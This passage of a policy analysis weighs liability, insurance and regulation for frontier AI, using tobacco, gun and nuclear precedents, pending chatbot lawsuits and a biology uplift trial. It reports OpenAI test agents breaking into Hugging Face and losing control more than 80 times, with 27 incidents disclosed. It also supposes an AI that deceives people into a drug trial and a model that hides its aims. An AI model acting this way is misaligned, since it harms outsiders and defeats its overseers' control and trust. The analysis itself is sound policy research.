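For decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost, often because juries thought the smokers had chosen the risk. In the 1990s, US states, which had not chosen that risk, sued the companies for deceptive marketing and for the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

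In November 1998 the four largest cigarette manufacturers settled with 46 states, the other four states having already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters, close their main lobbying and research bodies, fund antismoking campaigns, and publish millions of pages of internal documents. Cigarettes stayed on sale, and no court had to decide whether they were defective.

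The yearly payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so the settlement works much like a tax. The leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once, and smoking fell. The price increase probably did more for public health than the limits on marketing. According to the Federal Trade Commission, cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003, most of it on price discounts. King and Siegel reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001 that advertising of youth brands in magazines with many young readers rose in the year after the settlement.

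The antismoking campaigns seem to have worked better. Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the national "truth" campaign, which the settlement paid for, accounted for about 22% of the decline in smoking among students between 1999 and 2002.

Smokers paid most of the cost of the deal. Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon reported in *Tobacco Control* in 2004 that it did the tobacco companies no major harm and that some of its terms appeared to raise their profits.

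A similar settlement with AI developers would have the same weakness as a flat token tax unless the payments depended on each developer's safeguards. Tobacco is also a closer precedent for chatbots that harm their own users than for cyberattacks. Cigarettes injure people through ordinary use, so the states never had to explain why a company should pay for a customer's crime, and epidemiologists could measure the damage across a population.

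### The 2005 shield for gun makers

American cities tried the same approach against gun makers, and Congress stopped them. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil suits against makers and sellers of guns for harm that results from someone else's criminal misuse. It has six exceptions:

- The seller was convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the buyer would use it in a violent or drug crime.
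- The seller entrusted a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or was negligent because it broke a safety law.
- The maker or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and this led to the harm.
- The gun didn't meet the terms of a contract or warranty.
- A defect injured someone during intended or reasonably foreseeable use. But if a person fired the gun deliberately and committed a crime by doing so, the law treats that act as the only legal cause.
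- The US attorney general is enforcing federal gun laws.

The exception for companies that break the law has mattered most. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, families sued Remington over how it had marketed the rifle used in the attack. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state's unfair trade practices law could support the claim, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But the exception did not cover Mexico's suit against several American gun companies, which the US Supreme Court unanimously threw out in 2025. Mexico had alleged that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, but the court found that it had not plausibly shown that they took part in the illegal sales.

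There is little research on how the 2005 law changed gun makers' behavior. Earlier events suggest the threat of liability had some effect. In 2000, Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to add locks, develop guns that only their owners could fire, and restrict the dealers it supplied, in return for relief from many of the suits. Gun owners boycotted the company, and the agreement was largely defunct within a couple of years. Dealers may have responded more. Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues found in 2006 that the supply of new guns to Chicago criminals fell by about 46% after the city carried out undercover stings on dealers and sued them. The stings and the suit came together, so their effects can't be separated, and results in two other cities were less clear.

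No comparable federal statute protects AI developers, so in the case of the Florida State University shooting, the maker of the gun has a defense that OpenAI lacks. If Congress gave developers the same shield, the hospital would probably lose even if the model had a serious design defect, because the attacker's crime would count as the only legal cause. The hospital could still sue if the developer had ignored a warning about the attacker or had knowingly broken a law on selling AI models. A shield with these exceptions would make rules such as SB 53 more important, because knowingly breaking one could expose a developer to lawsuits that the shield would otherwise block.

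### Pending AI cases

As far as published reports show, by early December 2026 no court had entered a final judgment against an AI developer in any of the cases below.

| Case | Court | Claims | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal court in Florida | Defective design and failure to warn, after a death | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; later settled |
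| Coordinated ChatGPT cases | San Francisco Superior Court | Product liability and negligence, over deaths and psychological harm | Twelve cases coordinated in February 2026 |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Federal court in San Francisco | Reinforcing a user's delusions before a murder-suicide | Judge let the suit continue in April 2026 |
| Victims of the Florida State shooting v. OpenAI | Federal court in Florida | Helping the gunman plan | OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended claims in November 2026 |
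| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | State court in Highlands County | Negligence, product liability, deceptive practices, public nuisance and others | State requested an injunction in September 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Filed October 14, 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Filed November 16, 2026 |

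#### Deaths and self-harm

Most private suits concern harm to a chatbot's own user. The motion to coordinate the San Francisco cases described eight suits, five of which claim wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported that lawyers filed three more suits in the same court in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

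OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service in the coordinated cases. If the court agrees, the product liability claims fail, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The article also reports that the Garcia court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims attacked particular design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether AI is a product or a service as still open after that ruling. Both readings can be right if the judge decided only that the plaintiff had alleged enough for the case to proceed. Garcia has since settled, so it will not provide a fuller answer.

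Developers may also invoke the First Amendment or Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Neither defense helped Meta and YouTube in a recent trial over social media addiction. A California jury awarded millions of dollars to a young user, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand because the harm came from the design of the platforms, not from their content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) warns that appeals courts have not settled the matter. Design will also be harder to separate from content for a chatbot, since its design produces its words.

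Two suits over one murder-suicide bear more directly on external harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not proceed alongside the state suit, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that a design might harm a third party without causing a user's suicide in the same way. Adams's estate will have to establish that a developer is liable for a user's violence against someone else.

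#### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people at the university in April 2025. Law enforcement officials say the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus he could kill the most people, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI has contested nearly every element of the victims' suits. It argued in a motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. After the plaintiffs amended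 their claims, OpenAI asked the court on November 25 to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The company also says that ChatGPT only gave factual answers that anyone could find on the internet. This is a serious argument about causation, because a gunman who could have found the same facts elsewhere might have done the same thing without ChatGPT. The argument would be much weaker in a case about Astra's full capabilities, because nobody can look up a working exploit for an undiscovered flaw.

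Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The complaint has ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each of negligence and product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Dickerson (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court (*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

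On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Published reports show no ruling. If the judge granted the request, Florida would have something close to an approval rule without legislation. The eight states that sued in October also want limits on models that can improve themselves, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

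Uthmeier seems to think existing law isn't enough. He has proposed a statute that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

#### Agents that break into other companies

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No criminal customer was involved. OpenAI also could not defend itself in California by saying that the agents had acted on their own, because a state law in force since January 2026 rules out that defense.

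Causation would therefore be much easier to prove than in the hospital's case, but there was less damage. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and it found no impact on its other customer-facing products. Hugging Face could probably claim the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. OpenAI might try to reduce that sum because the agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's software.

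A suit by the state avoids this difficulty because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't have to prove what Hugging Face lost. He claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety and that the way it develops models is a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

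The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. California also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court instead counted each Californian whom OpenAI misled. An order requiring OpenAI to change its practices may matter more than the penalties.

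OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* made much the same defense in 1932 and lost. But the reply has some force against a public nuisance claim, because a court order requiring one company to change its testing would not bind its competitors.

Other states may follow. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) describes a group of 15 states that has demanded information about the break-in. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering actions over intrusions by AI agents, generally under broad consumer protection laws. Those laws are easier to use than negligence law, but they target what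 a company told the public, so a developer that openly admitted its testing was dangerous would be harder to sue for deception.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and expressly includes AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

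A claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defense.

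The directive also deals with two of the hospital's problems of proof. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules could matter more for AI models than the new definition of a product.

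A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's rule is meant for cases where an attacker exploits a security flaw in the defective product itself. In the hospital's case, that product would be the hospital's software. European courts have not yet decided whether the AI model would also count as defective because its safeguards let the attacker build the exploit.

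But the hospital could not use the directive, which compensates only natural persons. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used professionally. A patient injured because the computers were down could sue under the directive, while the hospital would need ordinary national law to recover its $2 million. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but Kierans and colleagues note that it had been abandoned by early 2025.

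Astra and Fable 5 went on sale before the December date, so the versions released by then generally remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly apply to software. That may not matter for long, since a new model or a substantial modification after the date falls under the new rules.

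## Losses larger than the developer can pay

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to be careful only up to the amount it can pay. A company is judgment-proof for a harm if it can't pay the full damages, even if it could easily pay for smaller harms. Any large developer could cover one hospital's $2 million loss, but if a model helped someone shut down a national power grid, the losses might be more than any developer could pay.

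### A precaution worth taking

Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer treats a liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone who owns $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders him to pay $30,000 or $100,000.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a 0.1% chance this year of causing $1 trillion of harm (all the figures are invented). The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $100 million and halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but the developer's expected payment by only $5 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't take it.

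The same shortfall makes the developer too willing to take the risk. If the model earns it $200 million, the release still looks profitable after $10 million in expected damages, even though the expected harm is five times the profit.

The result changes with the developer's wealth and with the liability rule.

| What the developer can pay | Expected payment without the precaution | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it take the $100 million precaution? |
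|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | No |
| $150 billion | $150 million | $75 million | $150 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution halves the developer's expected payment, so it is worthwhile only for a developer that can pay more than $200 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves the whole expected payment and the threshold falls to $100 billion. Shavell concluded for this reason that the problem is less serious under negligence. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know about the precaution and treat omitting it as careless.

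A judgment-proof company may even take too much care, because its victims in effect pay for part of its precautions. If it goes bankrupt, they can't collect the money it spent on them. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, argue that excessive precaution can't occur if the precaution only reduces the size of the harm. The effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes, since a 0.1% chance of bankruptcy takes at most $100,000 off the company's expected cost of a $100 million precaution.

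### What current valuations imply

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that commercial insurers will sell a single company at most about $20 billion of cover. According to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of that size themselves, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI, then valued at about $60 billion and $300 billion, would have depended on investors to put in more money after a disaster.

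Valuations have risen much higher since then. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If the company went bankrupt, its owners would lose all of that, so they would want it to take the precaution in the example.

The victims would be much worse off, because a company's valuation isn't cash they can collect. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms and its staff, and the staff can leave. If a bankruptcy court could raise only $50 billion, the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would recover 5% of their losses.

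A larger disaster would leave even a $1.4 trillion company unable to pay the damages. A million deaths, valued at $10 million each (close to the figure that American agencies use), come to $10 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is again 0.1%, a $1 billion precaution that halves that chance would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion. It would reduce the owners' expected losses by only $700 million, because they can lose no more than the company is worth, so they would have no financial reason to take the precaution.

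A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to a parent company or anyone else who controls the injurer, which works if they have assets to lose.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No damages award can deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or close the courts. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes collecting the money earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster. The court would make the developer pay for the injury, plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had taken.

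One example is an AI system that runs a trial of a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them become very ill and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people against the wishes of its users and developers. A more patient system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

The size of each award would depend on how many warning cases occur for every catastrophe. If 1,000 warning cases occur for each $1 trillion catastrophe, awards of $1 billion per case would cover the expected harm, and the $10 billion developer could pay each one. If only 10 occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. Weil concedes that if warnings are that rare, punitive damages probably won't deter developers from taking the most extreme risks, and governments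 may need something like the approval rules for medicines.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning case with an identifiable victim and a developer that could afford to pay. Other dangers may come without warning. A model that hides its aims might do nothing suspicious until it can do great harm, and a terrorist who uses a model to design a biological weapon may not carry out smaller attacks first.

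Even when there is a warning, the court has to estimate the larger danger from it. Breaking into a company's servers and shutting down a power grid may take similar skills, but nobody knows how many server break-ins to expect for each grid shutdown. If the court assumes 1,000 when the true number is 10,000, the award will be ten times too high.

American law is another obstacle. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, a $1 billion award would be 200 times its loss. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but could not remove a constitutional limit.

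Punitive damages for small incidents also reduce the risk of a catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent the incidents would prevent the catastrophe too. Better control over what agents can reach on a network might do both. But a developer could instead train its model to avoid just the small incidents that lead to lawsuits. The awards would then stop, but the risk of a catastrophe would remain, with fewer warnings than before. Courts could set higher awards where the two risks are closely linked, but they would have to estimate that link too.

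### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurance premium also makes a developer pay before a catastrophe. Full cover for the $1 trillion harm would cost at least the expected loss of $1 billion a year. The government would have to make insurance compulsory, because 99% of the premium would pay for losses that the $10 billion developer would otherwise leave to the victims, so it wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily.

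If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the $100 million precaution, it can offer to lower the premium by $500 million in return, which gives the developer a good reason to take the precaution.

Compulsory insurance can make a developer less careful if the insurer can't check what precautions it takes. The premium is then the same whatever the developer does, and the insurer pays for any accident, so the developer may drop even cheap precautions that it would have taken with its own $10 billion at risk. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy. The utility might cut back on inspections and staff training if these don't affect its premium. An AI developer's insurer would find it similarly hard to check whether employees take a filter's alerts seriously.

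The premium also depends on which harms the developer is legally liable for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that requiring insurance without liability would not make companies pay for the harm they cause. If courts hold that developers owe nothing for crimes their customers commit, an insurer has no reason to charge for that risk beyond the cost of defending lawsuits.

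Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance. An insurer has the same difficulty, but it loses its own money if its estimate is too low, so it has a stronger reason than a tax agency to investigate the risk.

### When insurers inspect and when they exclude

Insurers often choose not to investigate new risks. When a new risk is small, they tend to sell policies with low limits and use the claims to decide what to charge later. They can't safely do this with a new catastrophic risk, so they usually exclude it or leave the market, as many did with terrorism after September 11, 2001.

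An insurer is more likely to inspect a customer that could cause it a very large loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find.

AI insurance in late 2025 fit this pattern. Insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the small losses so far, such as those from a chatbot inventing facts. Few of these policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. Insurers had begun to respond by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies.

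Munich Re, Chubb and several startups did offer cover designed for AI, but only for small and medium accidents, according to Trout, who works for one of the startups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

Catastrophes remained almost entirely uninsured. Policies commonly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for each claim. An attack on industrial control systems, one of the worst cases that OpenAI considers for Astra, could easily fall under these exclusions. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. A payment of $300 million would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion loss.

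### Would compulsory insurance reduce harm?

In Trout's model, insurance makes companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. But insurers can also make them more careful by inspecting them, adjusting premiums, refusing cover or paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which can happen only where companies were taking too little care to begin with.

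He sees little scope for this in accidents that hurt a product's own users, because customers will abandon a product that often fails them. He sees much more in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where neither the threat of lost sales nor experience of past losses gives a developer enough reason to be careful.

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that developers' inability to pay for large losses is not the main reason they take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. Developers also underinvest in safety research that their rivals can copy, and each can damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer that covered all of them could fund the research and hold them to a minimum standard.

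In the $1 trillion example, the premium would not give the developer enough reason to take the $100 million precaution. If an insurer provides $20 billion of cover, its expected loss is $20 million, and the precaution would reduce that by only $10 million. Any discount based on the insurer's own losses would be too small to persuade the developer. The insurer could make the precaution a condition of cover, but it would expect to gain only $10 million by doing so. A premium could do much more to prevent a $15 billion disaster, because the policy would cover the whole loss.

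Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate that applies to a few major developers and covers only catastrophic risks. It would encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. He thinks a broad mandate with limits of around $100 million would be worse, because it would mostly cover small accidents that the market already handles.

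His employer would probably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research. His argument also applies better to accidents than to customers' crimes. He acknowledges that insurers have more trouble reducing losses from deliberate attacks, because criminals change their tactics and protecting one target can lead them to attack another.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to make the skeptical case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout's summary, they found that insurers had helped clients avoid liability in ways that made harm more likely. After a breach, for example, the insurer may bring in lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential, which makes the client harder to sue but also keeps others from learning how the attackers got in.

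Trout agrees that this is the worst way for insurance to fail. He proposes making liability clearer and stricter, because a developer that has to pay regardless of fault gains less from hiding its carelessness. The developer would still gain from hiding evidence that an attacker had used its model, so the government would need to require developers to keep and disclose their logs.

The skeptics are probably right about the insurance that companies can buy now, which has low limits and broad exclusions. Compulsory cover has worked better in some other industries. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that after Texas tightened its insurance requirements for oil and gas producers, small firms, which were the most likely to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy, produced less and their environmental record improved. But Texas regulators and insurers knew what an abandoned oil well costs to clean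 up, and nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is a closer precedent because insurers at first refused to cover it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure accident victims received compensation and to limit what the industry would have to pay.

Under the current rules, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of who caused it. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that amount, though Congress must by law consider further compensation.

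Compulsory insurance didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The insurers' inspections may still have helped, since nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without them. But pooling was a weak incentive. Since 1975 every operator had faced a bill for accidents at other companies' plants, yet the industry set up no effective system for policing itself until after Three Mile Island, as Trout points out.

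The operators then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation and thinks AI developers should build something similar before they have a disaster.

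AI developers might find that harder. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, so they have a direct interest in preventing accidents. A mutual for AI developers would mostly cover harm to strangers. The nuclear institute could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to revoke a plant's license. The institute once gave the commission damaging information about a plant owner, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No American agency has comparable licensing power over AI developers.

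Pooling would also work differently among so few companies. If five developers shared every large loss equally, a careless one would pass four-fifths of each large loss it caused on to its competitors. They would have a strong reason to monitor it, but to do so they would need access to its secrets and probably an exemption from antitrust law.

The act's cap on liability is its most disputed part. Critics call it a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against losses above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 a year per reactor. Estimates can differ this much because there have been too few very large accidents to show how likely they are.

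Defenders of the cap reply that bankruptcy would limit payments anyway, and that victims could get less from one bankrupt utility than from the pool. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 supports both sides. Japan did not cap the operator's liability, and compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, several times the American limit. But the company could pay only because the government rescued it.

Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can rely on rules to prevent harm. Nobody knows how to make frontier AI safe, so he wants developers to treat every possible harm as a threat to their own profits. Trout favors strict but limited liability for a narrow set of AI catastrophes.

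The effect of capping AI developers' liability would depend on how rich they are. A $16 billion pool would give victims of the $10 billion developer more money to share than they would have without the act. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a $16 billion cap would reduce the expected payment from $1 billion to at most $16 million, so the developer would no longer have a financial reason to take the $100 million precaution. The cap would make that developer judgment-proof by law even though it could pay more. Congress could avoid this by requiring insurance and pooled payments while leaving the developer that caused the harm liable for the rest.

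## Choosing an instrument when the harm is uncertain

A corrective tax, a damages award and an insurance premium all depend on an estimate of harm. An approval decision does too, because officials must weigh the risk of a sale against its benefits. For frontier AI, these estimates are rough even where researchers have run careful experiments. Economists have worked out which instruments do the least damage when officials' estimates are wrong, and the size of the uncertainty matters less than one might expect.

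### A trial with 153 novices

Developers filter requests about biology because a model might help someone without training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give novices that kind of practical help. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

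The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through each task even when they didn't finish it. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

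So few people finished that the researchers afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered novices, made no difference, or more than doubled their success. The trial was too small to give a much narrower range. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take 300 to 400 people in each group.

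Expert opinion was not a reliable guide. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate, from 12% to 27%, but both groups did far worse than predicted.

Suppose that novices trying to make biological weapons would cause expected losses of $1 billion a year without AI (an invented figure), and that these losses rise in proportion to the novices' chance of completing the core sequence. In the researchers' model, AI multiplies that chance by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A corrective tax should then raise $320 million a year from AI developers at the central estimate and $1.35 billion at the top of the interval, while at the bottom the government would owe developers $310 million a year.

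The true range is wider, because the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. We also learn little from it about trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer. Participants used models that are now old, starting with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

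### Prices and limits

Officials who have to act on such poor estimates can set a price or a limit. With a price, the developer pays a fixed amount for each unit of safety it fails to provide, and decides how much to provide. A corrective tax scaled to safety works this way, and strict liability roughly does too. With a limit, officials require a fixed amount of safety. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the two are equivalent if officials know all the costs and benefits, and worked out which does better if they don't.

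Suppose officials think ten units of safety is the right amount, because at that point a little more safety costs the developer $10 a unit and prevents $10 of harm a unit. Each added unit raises the cost of the next by $2. Officials can order ten units or set a price of $10 a unit. After they decide, the developer finds that safety costs $2 a unit more than officials expected.

The developer still provides ten units of safety under the limit, but under the price it stops at nine, where the cost of adding safety is back down to $10. The tenth unit would have cost $11 on average. If the value of safety falls by $1 with each unit added, the tenth unit was worth $10.50, so society is 50 cents better off under the price. If the value falls by $6 with each unit, the tenth was worth $13, and society is $2 worse off.

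If safety is $2 cheaper than expected, the developer adds an eleventh unit at an average cost of $9. That unit is worth $9.50 in the first case and $7 in the second, so society again gains 50 cents or loses $2.

Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a limit is:

Δ = *s*(*B* + *C*) / (2*C*²)

Here *s* is the variance of the cost shock, which measures how far costs may differ from what officials expect. *C* is the slope of marginal cost, or how much each unit of safety raises the cost of the next. *B* is the slope of marginal benefit, a negative number because each unit of safety usually prevents less harm than the one before. In the example, *C* is 2 and the shock is $2 in either direction, so *s* is 4. If *B* is −1, the formula gives +0.5, and if *B* is −6, it gives −2.

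A price is therefore better than a limit if the benefit curve is flatter than the cost curve, and worse if it is steeper. Officials should therefore use limits where harm rises steeply as safety falls short. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering pilots a price per flight would find the cheapest planes, but too few might come, and people would die. He also mentions a defense just strong enough to neutralize an attack, which is close to the case of a developer whose filters barely hold.

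#### Which AI harms rise steeply?

Harm can be enormous without rising steeply. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, cutting its yearly probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $100 million, whether the probability starts at 0.10% or 0.02%. Measured in units of risk, the benefit curve is flat, and the formula favors a price. (The developer would still have to be able to pay it.)

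The argument for limits is stronger if slightly weaker safeguards can sharply increase risk. A filter that takes an attacker months to defeat may deter nearly everyone, while a slightly weaker one may be defeated by a single trick that spreads online within a day. Severe cyberattacks and biological weapons plausibly fit this pattern. Fraud using slightly more persuasive messages probably doesn't, because ten million messages do about ten times the harm of one million. The biology trial can't settle this because it compared AI without classifiers to no AI. Estimating how risk changes as safeguards weaken would require results at several levels of protection.

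Costs also matter, because if each unit of safety costs about the same as the last, a small mistake in the price leads the developer to provide far too much or far too little. In the example with *B* at −1, lowering *C* from 2 to 0.5 changes the result from +0.5 to −4. Some AI safeguards may have flat costs, since running a filter on the millionth request costs about as much as running it on the first. Weitzman suspected that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than limits can.

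#### Several developers

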